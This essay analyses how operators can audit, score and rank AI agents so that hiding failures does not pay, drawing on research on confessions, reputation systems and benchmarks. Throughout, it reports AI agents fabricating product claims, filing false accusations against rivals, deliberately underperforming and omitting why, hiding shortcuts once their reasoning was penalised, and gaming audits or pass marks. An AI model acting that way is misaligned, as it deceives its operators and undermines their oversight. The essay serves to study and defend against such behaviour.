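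But rating agents only on the defects they find would be unfair to honest agents. Runs that admitted incomplete coverage missed 77% of the defects, more than any other group, partly because such admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Those runs would be ranked last, although they were the only incomplete reviews that warned the reader.

### Where to check more often

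Random audits are equally likely to select any task, but some errors do more damage than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* suggests selecting some tasks by risk and the rest by random or stratified sampling to track trends. The operator then has to correct for the different audit rates when estimating failures.

Suppose an agent claims success on 100 important tasks and 900 routine ones. The operator audits half of the important tasks and 5% of the routine ones, and finds 10 failures among the important tasks and 2 among the routine ones. That is 12 failures in 95 audits, or 12.6%, which overstates the overall failure rate because important tasks are more than half of the audits but only a tenth of all tasks. Dividing each count by its audit rate gives an estimate of 20 + 40 = 60 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 6%.

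These audit rates also affect the agent's incentives. If the agent can tell which tasks are routine and those audits are the only check, its chance of being caught on them is at most 5%, and falsely claiming success benefits it on average unless the penalty L is above 19. If it can't tell the two groups apart, its chance of being caught is the average rate of 9.5%, and a penalty just above 9.5 is enough. Su recommends choosing the claims to check at random for a similar reason, arguing that an agent that games its rating can ignore audits it can predict.

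The operator also has to audit more often when a false claim earns more. In the model by Das and colleagues, lying stops being worthwhile when the audit probability exceeds the payment divided by the penalty. If a false success earns 1 point and an audit takes away 4, the operator has to audit more than 25% of such claims. If it earns 2 points and the penalty stays the same, the operator has to audit more than 50%. Admissions of failure need no audits in that model, because nobody gains by making them falsely. But an agent that abstains to save effort does gain, so an operator should still check some admissions.

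At L = 3, reducing a trusted agent's detection rate from 30% to 10% makes it profitable for the agent to hide known failures, just when it is getting more and higher-stakes work. An operator who wants to check agents with good records less often can keep a minimum audit rate for every agent or raise the penalty as the rate falls.

When agents build on each other's work, *BRA-Audit* (2026) places a limited number of checks where an error would spread to the largest number of later steps. For example, an error in a shared price list would affect every quote based on it, so checking the list is more useful than checking a single quote.

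Su also proposes choosing between kinds of check by how much each one reduces the chance of missing a failure per dollar. Suppose rerunning an agent's tests costs $1 and finds 40% of failures, while a human review costs $10 and finds 80%. On Su's logarithmic measure, the tests achieve about three times as much per dollar, so the operator should pay for them first. If the two checks miss failures independently, together they find 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 88% of failures. They find fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

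### Rating sellers on complaints alone

Sometimes only the seller knows whether a claim is true. Yang and colleagues simulated a market of language-model sellers in which the platform could not verify claims such as "fully waterproof". Its only evidence was complaints, some of which satisfied buyers had filed by mistake.

The models saw some of a product's true features and could add others to its listing. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model, even though the prompt told them to list only genuine ones. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of that instruction. Only the one that warned of complaints and a penalty helped much, and only with two of the four models. Buyers, also played by language models, chose a listing with a single invented feature over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

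The proposed rating, called CARP, gives each seller a reputation r between 0 and 1, and sellers with lower reputations reach fewer buyers. Reputation recovers gradually, and in each round it falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints, c sets the overall strength and λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with high reputations. In the main simulation, satisfied buyers complain 5% of the time, τ is about 7.5% and λ is about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 7% therefore loses nothing. At 20%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

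The heavier penalty compensates for a lower detection rate, much as raising L does in the simple formula. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each false claim draws fewer complaints. They chose the size of this effect without data. The platform can estimate τ from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

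Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, but only 89% when its tolerance was removed. They kept 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established methods, including the Beta reputation rule. The combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was also lowest under CARP with all four models.

However, the penalty itself did almost nothing to make the models more honest. In all these comparisons, the sellers also received SPARC, a short reminder, sent after a fall in reputation, to reverse whatever they had just changed. When a generic note replaced SPARC, sellers under the penalty fabricated about as much as sellers who faced no penalty.

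With SPARC, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most and by 17 and 34 points for the others. In those tests, the SPARC note stayed in the prompt after a seller's reputation first fell. When the note appeared only in rounds that followed a fall in reputation, sellers started fabricating again once their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because sellers whose reputation never fell kept fabricating. But SPARC tells the seller what to do, so the models may have been following an instruction. A version of SPARC that appeared in every round made sellers more honest even when lying didn't affect their reputation. A platform also can't count on independent sellers to install a note that makes their listings less attractive. Without the note, the sellers stay dishonest, though CARP still protects buyers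 by sending fewer of them to those sellers.

If a rating system tolerates some complaints, sellers can fabricate just enough to stay below the limit. When the researchers told models to do this, the models fabricated far too much. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A perfectly calculating seller could mislead 2.3% of buyers without any penalty, or 12.5% if satisfied buyers mistakenly complained four times as often. The method fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, because complaints then carry almost no information about honesty.

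The evidence comes from simulations of five or six rounds in which a formula generated the complaints and no rivals filed false ones. The sellers were older models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models might respond to a falling reputation without a note, or might be better at staying just below the tolerance.

### Filtering accusations from other agents

Agents that work alongside each other can sometimes see failures that the operator misses, so the operator might let them report one another. But an agent that competes for work gains when a rival loses its place. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing businesses sharing a lake. Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned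 the bad actors on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

Under the simplest rule, any accusation removed the accused agent. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad actors filed many false accusations without being trained to, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake simulation, their accusations were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the accurate accusations were also self-interested, since overfishing by others reduces everyone's catch.

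Having a small language model check each accusation first helped in nearly all the simulations, but an accuser who failed the check could try again in the next round. Removing anyone whose accusation fails the check prevents that, but it also removes honest agents who make a mistake and those whose correct accusations the checker rejects.

RepVote, a gentler alternative, tracks each accuser's record. An accuser with v confirmed accusations and f rejected ones has a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so a newcomer starts at two thirds. The system adds up the reliability of everyone who accuses an agent and checks that agent only if the total reaches two thirds. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone. An accuser with one confirmed accusation and five rejected ones has a reliability of one third, so it would take two such accusers to trigger a check.

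An agent can keep its influence under RepVote by mixing true accusations with false ones. After ten of each, its reliability is still 12/23, or 0.52. A stricter version, EscRepVote, counts the first false accusation as k rejections, the second as 2k and so on. With k = 3, ten false accusations count as 165 rejections, and the same agent's reliability falls to 12/178, or 0.07.

The table compares the rules when the bad agents are the fine-tuned models. The score measures how well a rule removes bad agents while keeping good ones, and random removal scores 1.

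| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove accusers who fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt also tested bad actors they had prompted to be aggressive or to abuse the reporting system, for 12 combinations in all. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them. Removing accusers who fail the check worked best when the prompt told bad actors to attack others with accusations, because doing so got them removed. But that rule did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots, so it is risky for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect.

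All the rules except the simplest depend on the checker, and in these simulations no agent tried to fool it. A checker that misses a well-hidden failure will reject a true accusation, and under EscRepVote the accuser then loses influence. That would discourage agents from reporting well-hidden failures, which are the reports an operator most needs. Auditing a sample of rejected accusations and restoring influence to accusers who turn out to be right would reduce the problem.

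## Paying agents to report their own failures

An agent that knows it has failed can report the failure with almost no effort, whereas the operator would need an audit to find it. Hiding a known failure scores 1 − d(1 + L) on average, where d is the detection rate. The operator can't easily raise d but can choose the score for admitting a failure.

### A smaller penalty for coming forward

Regulators face the same choice with companies that break rules. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $10,000 and inspectors trace one spill in five to the company responsible. A company that keeps quiet pays $2,000 per spill on average. If the regulator instead fines companies $1,900 for spills they report themselves, reporting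 is cheaper than keeping quiet. A spill still costs almost as much as before, so companies have nearly the same reason to prevent one.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves the authorities money, because they don't have to track down anyone who reports. Offenders also bear less risk, because they pay a set amount instead of facing a chance of a large one.

With L = 3 and d = 30%, an agent that hides a known failure scores −0.2 points on average. The operator could therefore deduct 0.1 points for an admission, and the agent would still do better by admitting the failure. This small deduction also gives the agent a reason to say "I don't know" at the start instead of failing and then admitting it.

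Suppose an agent knows that it has failed 200 of 1,000 tasks, and an audit of a failed task detects the failure 80% of the time. If the agent claims success every time, the operator needs 375 audits to detect 30% of the failures, or about 60. If the agent admits all 200, the operator knows about every failure and needs only 300 audits to keep the same detection rate on the remaining 800 tasks.

Poor detection raises the reward needed for an admission. At d = 10%, hiding a failure earns 0.6 points on average, so the operator would have to award more than that for admitting it. Kaplow and Shavell's logic still holds in the sense that the reward barely weakens deterrence, but only because there was no deterrence to begin with.

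### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States has worked in a similar way since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes, to NASA. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers them conditional immunity from penalties, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The FAA set up the programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA.

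The immunity covers only inadvertent violations, according to NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which covers drones, also requires a report within 10 days and no violation on record in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

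By 2012 the system had received a million reports, and its director told the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. She credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

In exchange, the FAA gives up evidence about individuals. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2021) bars it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. NASA removes the reporter's identity before sharing what it learns, so the FAA can't use the reports to find the worst pilots. The reports are also a poor measure of how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to file them. NASA (2017) describes the system as a tool for learning and generating hypotheses, and explicitly not for accountability.

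An operator who copied these conditions exactly would protect agents that make honest mistakes but not agents that forge test results. Yet the best-known experiment with AI confessions was designed to reveal deliberate cheating.

### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report its own misconduct. The model first answers the user. A system message then prompts it to write a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

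A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward from cheating and also gets the confession reward. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on confessions 25% of the time and on ordinary tasks the rest of the time.

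In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not followed and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

The confession grader can also make mistakes, so a model could try to fool it too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to win. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. When the model is asked to confess, denying the cheat might also work half the time, but it can instead point to the line of code where it cheated. If that convinces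 the confession grader more than half the time, confessing honestly has the higher expected reward.

OpenAI tested this by training both the model's main answers and its confessions against a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The main answers got worse while the grader's scores for them rose. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the instructions.

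This is encouraging for operators with imperfect checks, but a word count is unusually easy to verify once someone points out the problem. A commenter in the forum thread *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a model could report something mostly harmless as the worst thing it did. Checking such a report means looking for something worse, which is as hard as checking the original work.

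### How often the model confessed

OpenAI ran twelve evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of responses, counting those with no misbehaviour in the total. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It* (Mitra, 2026) gives rates for eight of the evaluations. The last column is the share of responses with misbehaviour multiplied by the share of those without a confession.

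| Evaluation | Misbehaved | Confessed after misbehaving | Misbehaved without confessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an impossible task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks | 19.7% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| Made-up facts about people | 38.0% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| Made-up general knowledge | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 17.1% | 80.4% | 3.4% |
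| Covert rule-breaking | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The last row shows how misleading the 4.4% figure can be. On ordinary instructions, only 3.3% of responses contained an unconfessed failure, which is better than average, but the model left more than three quarters of its failures unreported. An operator needs to know that share. Mitra puts the average confession rate at about 74%, so roughly a quarter of failures go unreported on average.

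OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion. That explanation fits the results on ordinary instructions, but it fits covert rule-breaking less well, since the model failed to confess more than a third of those violations in a test meant to elicit scheming. The evaluations also tempted the model to misbehave in its main answer, not to lie in its confession, so they are weak evidence about a model with a reason to hide something.

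Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report plainly that it had failed an objective, rather than report that it was unsure. But when it had underperformed on purpose, the model would report submitting wrong answers and leave out that it had done so to stay below a score that would have blocked its deployment. An operator who read only the confession would conclude that the model lacked ability.

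Separate rewards don't completely isolate the confession from the answer, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does its work.

### Failures the agent doesn't recognise

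A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. Mitra reports that confession training didn't improve results on the two tests for made-up facts in the table, and may have made them slightly worse. According to OpenAI, this is because a model that believes something false will usually repeat it in the confession.

The same limit applies to agents that use tools. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%. Most of the agents that fabricated had never retried. Rewarding admissions would do little for either group, because the agents that kept retrying were already mostly honest and those that fabricated without retrying had apparently not detected the failure.

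Clearer error signals are an easier remedy than rewards. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. Dishonest reports fell about tenfold when one sentence added to the prompt gave agents a named way to report a failed tool. None of the nine production prompts the paper audited told agents what to do in this situation.

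An operator should also ask about a particular piece of work rather than the agent's general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things like lie under pressure or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the models' measured behaviour. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have been describing AI agents in general, with little knowledge of themselves in particular.

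Mitra suggests covering the gap with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, and cites work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in that work's calibration code, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. On models they had trained to hide a behaviour, three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Lie detectors also look only for statements the model believes are false, so they aren't designed to catch honest mistakes.

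A confession can also miss problems because its form is fixed. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning can reveal such problems, as long as the model has no incentive to hide them there.

### Google's accidental penalty on open reasoning

A training accident at Google shows what can happen when admissions are penalized. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety card.

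During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. If shortcuts really did become 26% more common, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

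Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). The post warns that after such training, developers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error, because the model no longer states its intention in its reasoning.

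Unlike a requested confession, a model's reasoning is meant to get the task done rather than to inform anyone, but the incentive is similar. An operator who searches agents' reasoning for admissions and marks down the agents that make them deliberately applies the same penalty. If a developer trains on those marks, the result could be the same.

### When confessions decide who gets work

OpenAI's method protects the model by not letting its confession affect the reward for its answer. A reputation system can't easily offer that protection, because its purpose is to use what the operator knows about an agent to decide which agent gets the next task.

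Suppose each failure on an agent's record loses it future work worth w points, whether the agent admitted the failure or the operator found it. At L = 3 and d = 30%, admitting a failure for 0 points now comes to −w, while hiding it comes to an average of −0.2 − 0.3w. Admitting is better only when w is below about 0.29, so even a modest loss of future work makes hiding the better choice.

Selection can do the same damage even when no agent responds to incentives. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks. The first fails 100 and admits them all. The second fails 150, admits 50 and hides 100, of which the operator finds 30. An operator who compares known failures counts 100 for the first agent and 80 for the second, and so gives the work to the worse and less honest agent.

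Operators could avoid this by ignoring confessions, but it would be unreasonable to keep sending invoices to an agent that admits to inventing prices. Several compromises let operators use some of the evidence while still giving agents a reason to confess.

The simplest way to use a confession is to act on the task without changing the agent's rating. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* suggests rejecting the response or sending it to a human reviewer. The customer doesn't receive the bad invoice, and the agent loses only the point it would have earned for a success. But the operator learns nothing about which agents to hire.

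As in aviation, an independent body could also pool the admissions, remove the agents' identities and report patterns, such as agents often inventing prices when a supplier's catalogue is offline, so that the operator can repair the catalogue. If 20 unrelated agents share a pool and one agent's admission loses the pool 1 point's worth of work, each agent bears 0.05 points, well below the 0.29 at which hiding a failure becomes worthwhile. But if all 20 are copies of one model and its developer trains on their combined score, the developer bears the full 1-point loss, and hiding becomes worthwhile again.

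An operator could also seal the confessions until the current version of an agent is retired, and then use them to decide whether to buy the next one. That decision would come after training has finished, so it couldn't change the model that confessed. But the developer would still want to sell the next version, and could train it to confess less.

The most useful compromise may be to count every confession but give more weight to hidden failures that the operator finds. If each of these loses the agent 1/d times as much future work as an admitted failure, hiding failures no longer protects the agent's standing on average. At d = 30%, the weight is 3.3. The second agent's record then shows 50 + 30 × 3.3, or about 150 failures, which is the true number, and the first agent ranks ahead of it. This is Kaplow and Shavell's rule applied to reputation, and the same weight both removes the incentive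 to hide failures and makes the count accurate on average. The estimate would still typically be off by about 15 in either direction, depending on how many hidden failures the operator happens to find.

A much larger weight would discourage hiding more strongly, but it would be unfair to agents that fail without knowing it. A third agent might fail 100 tasks, admit the 60 failures it knows about and miss the other 40, of which the operator finds 12. With a weight of 3.3 its record comes to 100 failures, but with a weight of 10 it comes to 180, and the agent ranks far behind the first one although it failed equally often and concealed nothing. The operator usually can't tell ignorance from concealment, which is a good reason to keep the weight only slightly above 1/d. The weight will never be exact, because the operator has to estimate d.

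### Confessing for the reward

AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to have penalties waived. This does little harm in aviation, because a report written out of self-interest can still describe a real hazard. But agents can produce unlimited reports of their own failures, and some will be false or trivial.

Models already make false confessions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that in OpenAI's five tests of made-up facts, the model correctly admitted making something up in 39.2% of responses and wrongly admitted it in 11%, so about one confession in five was false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that a control model, not trained to have a hidden goal, confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details largely followed the wording of the question.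 Newer models may be less prone to this, since Cooney and colleagues found false-confession rates of 17.5% to 20% for the older Llama 3.3 70B and at most 2.5% for recent Qwen models.

Awarding points for admissions would give agents a reason to fail on purpose. At L = 3 and d = 10%, an operator might offer 0.65 points for an admission, just above the 0.6 that hiding a failure earns. An agent could then accept the 150 hard tasks from the invented example, do no work and admit to failing them all. It would collect 97.5 points, while an agent that honestly said "I don't know" would get none. Even an easy task, which the agent has a 95% chance of getting right, earns only 0.98 points on average at that detection rate. If the agent counts the work as a loss of more than 0.33 points, it does better to fail on purpose. Better detection is safer, because above d = 25% the operator doesn't have to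 award points for admissions.

Trivial confessions need a different rule. An agent that has invented a price might admit only to a misaligned column so that the operator looks no further. The operator can remove this incentive by limiting the reduced penalty to the failure that the agent named. If an audit then finds the invented price, the full penalty applies. Requiring the agent to locate the failure also rules out a blanket statement such as "some figures may be inaccurate", which would otherwise cover every error in the report.

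The operator can also reward a report for its accuracy, as OpenAI's grader does, rather than for admitting failure. For each finished task, the agent states the probability that its work contains a failure. The operator audits a random sample of tasks and applies the Brier score to the probabilities stated for them. An agent that always confesses or always denies failure then loses points whenever an audit shows it was wrong. An unsure agent can state a probability such as 0.3 instead of having to confess or deny.

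## Building a lasting record and ranking agents by it

To choose between agents, an operator has to combine each agent's scores on many tasks. AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, does this for factual questions, using the penalty rule with L = 1. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which have short, exact answers and cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

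### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Accuracy, A, is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate, h, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, which include abstentions and partly right answers. Wrong answers therefore make up h(1 − A) of all questions, and the net score is

A − h(1 − A),

which Artificial Analysis multiplies by 100.

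A low hallucination rate can mean that an agent abstains too often. At L = 1, the invented agent does best by answering its easy and medium tasks, with an accuracy of 72%, a hallucination rate of 46% and a net score of 59. If it answers only the easy tasks, its hallucination rate falls to 7%, but its net score falls to 54.

An agent that always abstains has a perfect hallucination rate of 0 but a net score of 0. In early September 2026, a tiny model that came close to this, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. If it got 5% of the questions right, its net score would have been about 4. The leader on net score at the time, GPT-6 Astra, had 44.

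After Gemini 4 Carbon was released in late October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked it first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. These standings seem to predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were the top two models on the company's overall index by 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

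The table compares two of the current leaders with three models from November 2025. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the three figures for a model, the third is calculated from the formula. The last column shows the scores for the same answers with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score (L = 1) | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
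| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers, so Carbon scores higher at any penalty above about 0.54. An operator should therefore use accuracy and hallucination rate to calculate the share of wrong answers, then apply the penalty that fits the job. The published net score is the right summary only for an operator whose penalty is 1.

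In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so an agent that always abstained would have come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, mostly because it was much more accurate than its rivals. Easier questions don't explain the rise to 54 since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores fell by 2 points on average when it removed questions that had become too easy or were public.

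Jackson and colleagues list the high rank of the always-abstaining agent as a limitation and suggest a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, but the confidence above which a model should answer would also fall from one half to one third. The always-abstaining agent ranked high because 33 models scored worse than they would have by answering nothing, which is useful for an operator to know.

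Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its overall index, but in a different form. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 − h a weight of 5%. An agent that always abstains would earn 5 of the index's 100 points from these two components, the same as one that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest.

Splitting the score can even penalize a model for knowing more. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and abstains on 10, roughly as Fable 5.1 does. If it learns the answer to one question it declined, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its 22 errors become a larger share of the 31 questions it didn't get right. Its contribution to the index falls slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35, whereas the net score would rise by a full point.

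### When only the ranking or a pass mark counts

Near a cut-off, as in exams, an agent's chance of passing matters more than its expected score. Suppose an operator sets L = 3 so that agents will answer when they are more than 75% confident, and keeps only agents that score at least 480 points over 1,000 tasks. An agent with 479 points and one task left can pass only by answering correctly, so it should guess even if it has a 1% chance of being right. An agent with 480 points and one task left passes if it abstains and fails if it answers wrongly, so it should abstain even if it is 99% sure.

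The distortion starts before the last task. An agent that is 3 points short with ten medium tasks left cannot pass by abstaining. If it keeps answering until it reaches the line, it has a 27% chance of passing, even though each answer loses 0.6 points on average. An agent that reaches 480 points with 100 tasks left can decline all of them and keep its place.

Guessing is more likely to help a trailing agent when a ranking covers few questions, because luck evens out over many. Suppose a model is 2 points behind the leader of AA-Omniscience, which now has 3,000 questions. If it guesses on 300 questions that it has a 40% chance of getting right, its net score falls by 2 points on average. Luck would typically move the result by only about 0.6 points, so the model would almost certainly end up further behind. A trailing agent has much more reason to guess in a ranking based on 20 tasks.

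Rankings also distort stated probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose two agents predict whether a delivery will arrive on time, and the one with the better Brier score gets the next job. One agent states a 60% chance. The other believes the chance is 55%, and it would get its best average score by saying so, but it would then win only if the delivery is late, which it believes has a 45% chance. If it states 61% instead, it wins whenever the delivery is on time, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 55%.

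Lichtendahl and Winkler analyse this kind of contest in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). They find that forecasters who care about beating a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. A decision maker who understands how the forecasters compete can adjust for the exaggeration, but an operator would first have to know how much weight each agent gives to winning.

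Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues propose a repair in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), which is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With two agents whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (s₁ − s₂)/2,

where s₁ and s₂ are their scores. Each extra point of expected score now adds the same amount to the agent's chance of winning. Since an agent can't change its rival's score, it does best by maximising its own, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the way to do that.

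A single lottery often picks the worse agent. On the invented 1,000 tasks, the honest agent averages 0.898 Brier points per task, and the agent that always states 0.735 averages 0.805. In a lottery based on those averages, the better agent would win only about 55% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better agent would then win the prize about 80% of the time over 100 tasks, and more than 99% of the time over 1,000.

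An agent still does best by being honest because it can win at most one lottery per task, so a lucky gamble can't make up for several losses. This holds only if the outcome of one task doesn't change what the agent believes about another. That condition may fail when many answers depend on the same fact, such as whether a price list is current.

The same method works with penalty points once the operator rescales them to run from 0 to 1. At L = 3, an agent that guesses on a hard task lowers its chance of winning that task's lottery by 32.5 percentage points compared with abstaining. If there is plenty of work, the operator can divide it in those proportions instead of drawing lots. The weaker agent would still get a large share, which is the drawback of removing its reason to gamble.

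An operator can soften a pass mark in the same way. Instead of dropping every agent below 480 points, it could give an agent no work at 380 points, full work at 580, and half a percentage point more for each point in between. Agents near 380 or 580 would still have some reason to gamble or play safe, but a single point could no longer move an agent from no work to full work.

### Turning scores into a record

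The simplest lasting record is a count of good and bad outcomes. Beta reputation, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, estimates the chance that an agent's next outcome will be good as

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2),

where g is the number of good outcomes and b the number of bad ones. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and the rating moves less with each outcome as the record grows. The rule takes its name from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown probability.

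The operator has to decide how to log abstentions. If they count as neither good nor bad, they leave the rating unchanged. If honest abstentions count as good, an agent can reach a rating near 1 without completing any work.

Beta reputation gives an outcome from last year the same weight as one from today. This is reasonable if the agent behaves the same way throughout. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) criticises that assumption when it is applied to language models. Recency weighting relaxes the assumption by multiplying both counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome loses half its weight after 69 tasks.

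Suppose one agent completes 900 tasks without failure and then fails every second task of the next 100. A second agent fails every second task of its first 100 and then completes 900 without failure. Beta reputation, which counts every task equally, gives both 0.95. Recency weighting gives about 0.68 to the agent that got worse and 0.99 to the one that improved. Recent failures therefore barely lower the beta score of an agent with a long record, and under recency weighting any agent's old failures fade as it does more tasks.

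Recency weighting also lets an agent that can choose its tasks reduce the effect of a failure by doing easy work. Completing 69 trivial tasks halves the failure's weight, and software may finish them within minutes. The operator can prevent this by basing the weights on calendar time instead of the number of tasks, but the ratings of agents that get little work will then rest on very few outcomes.

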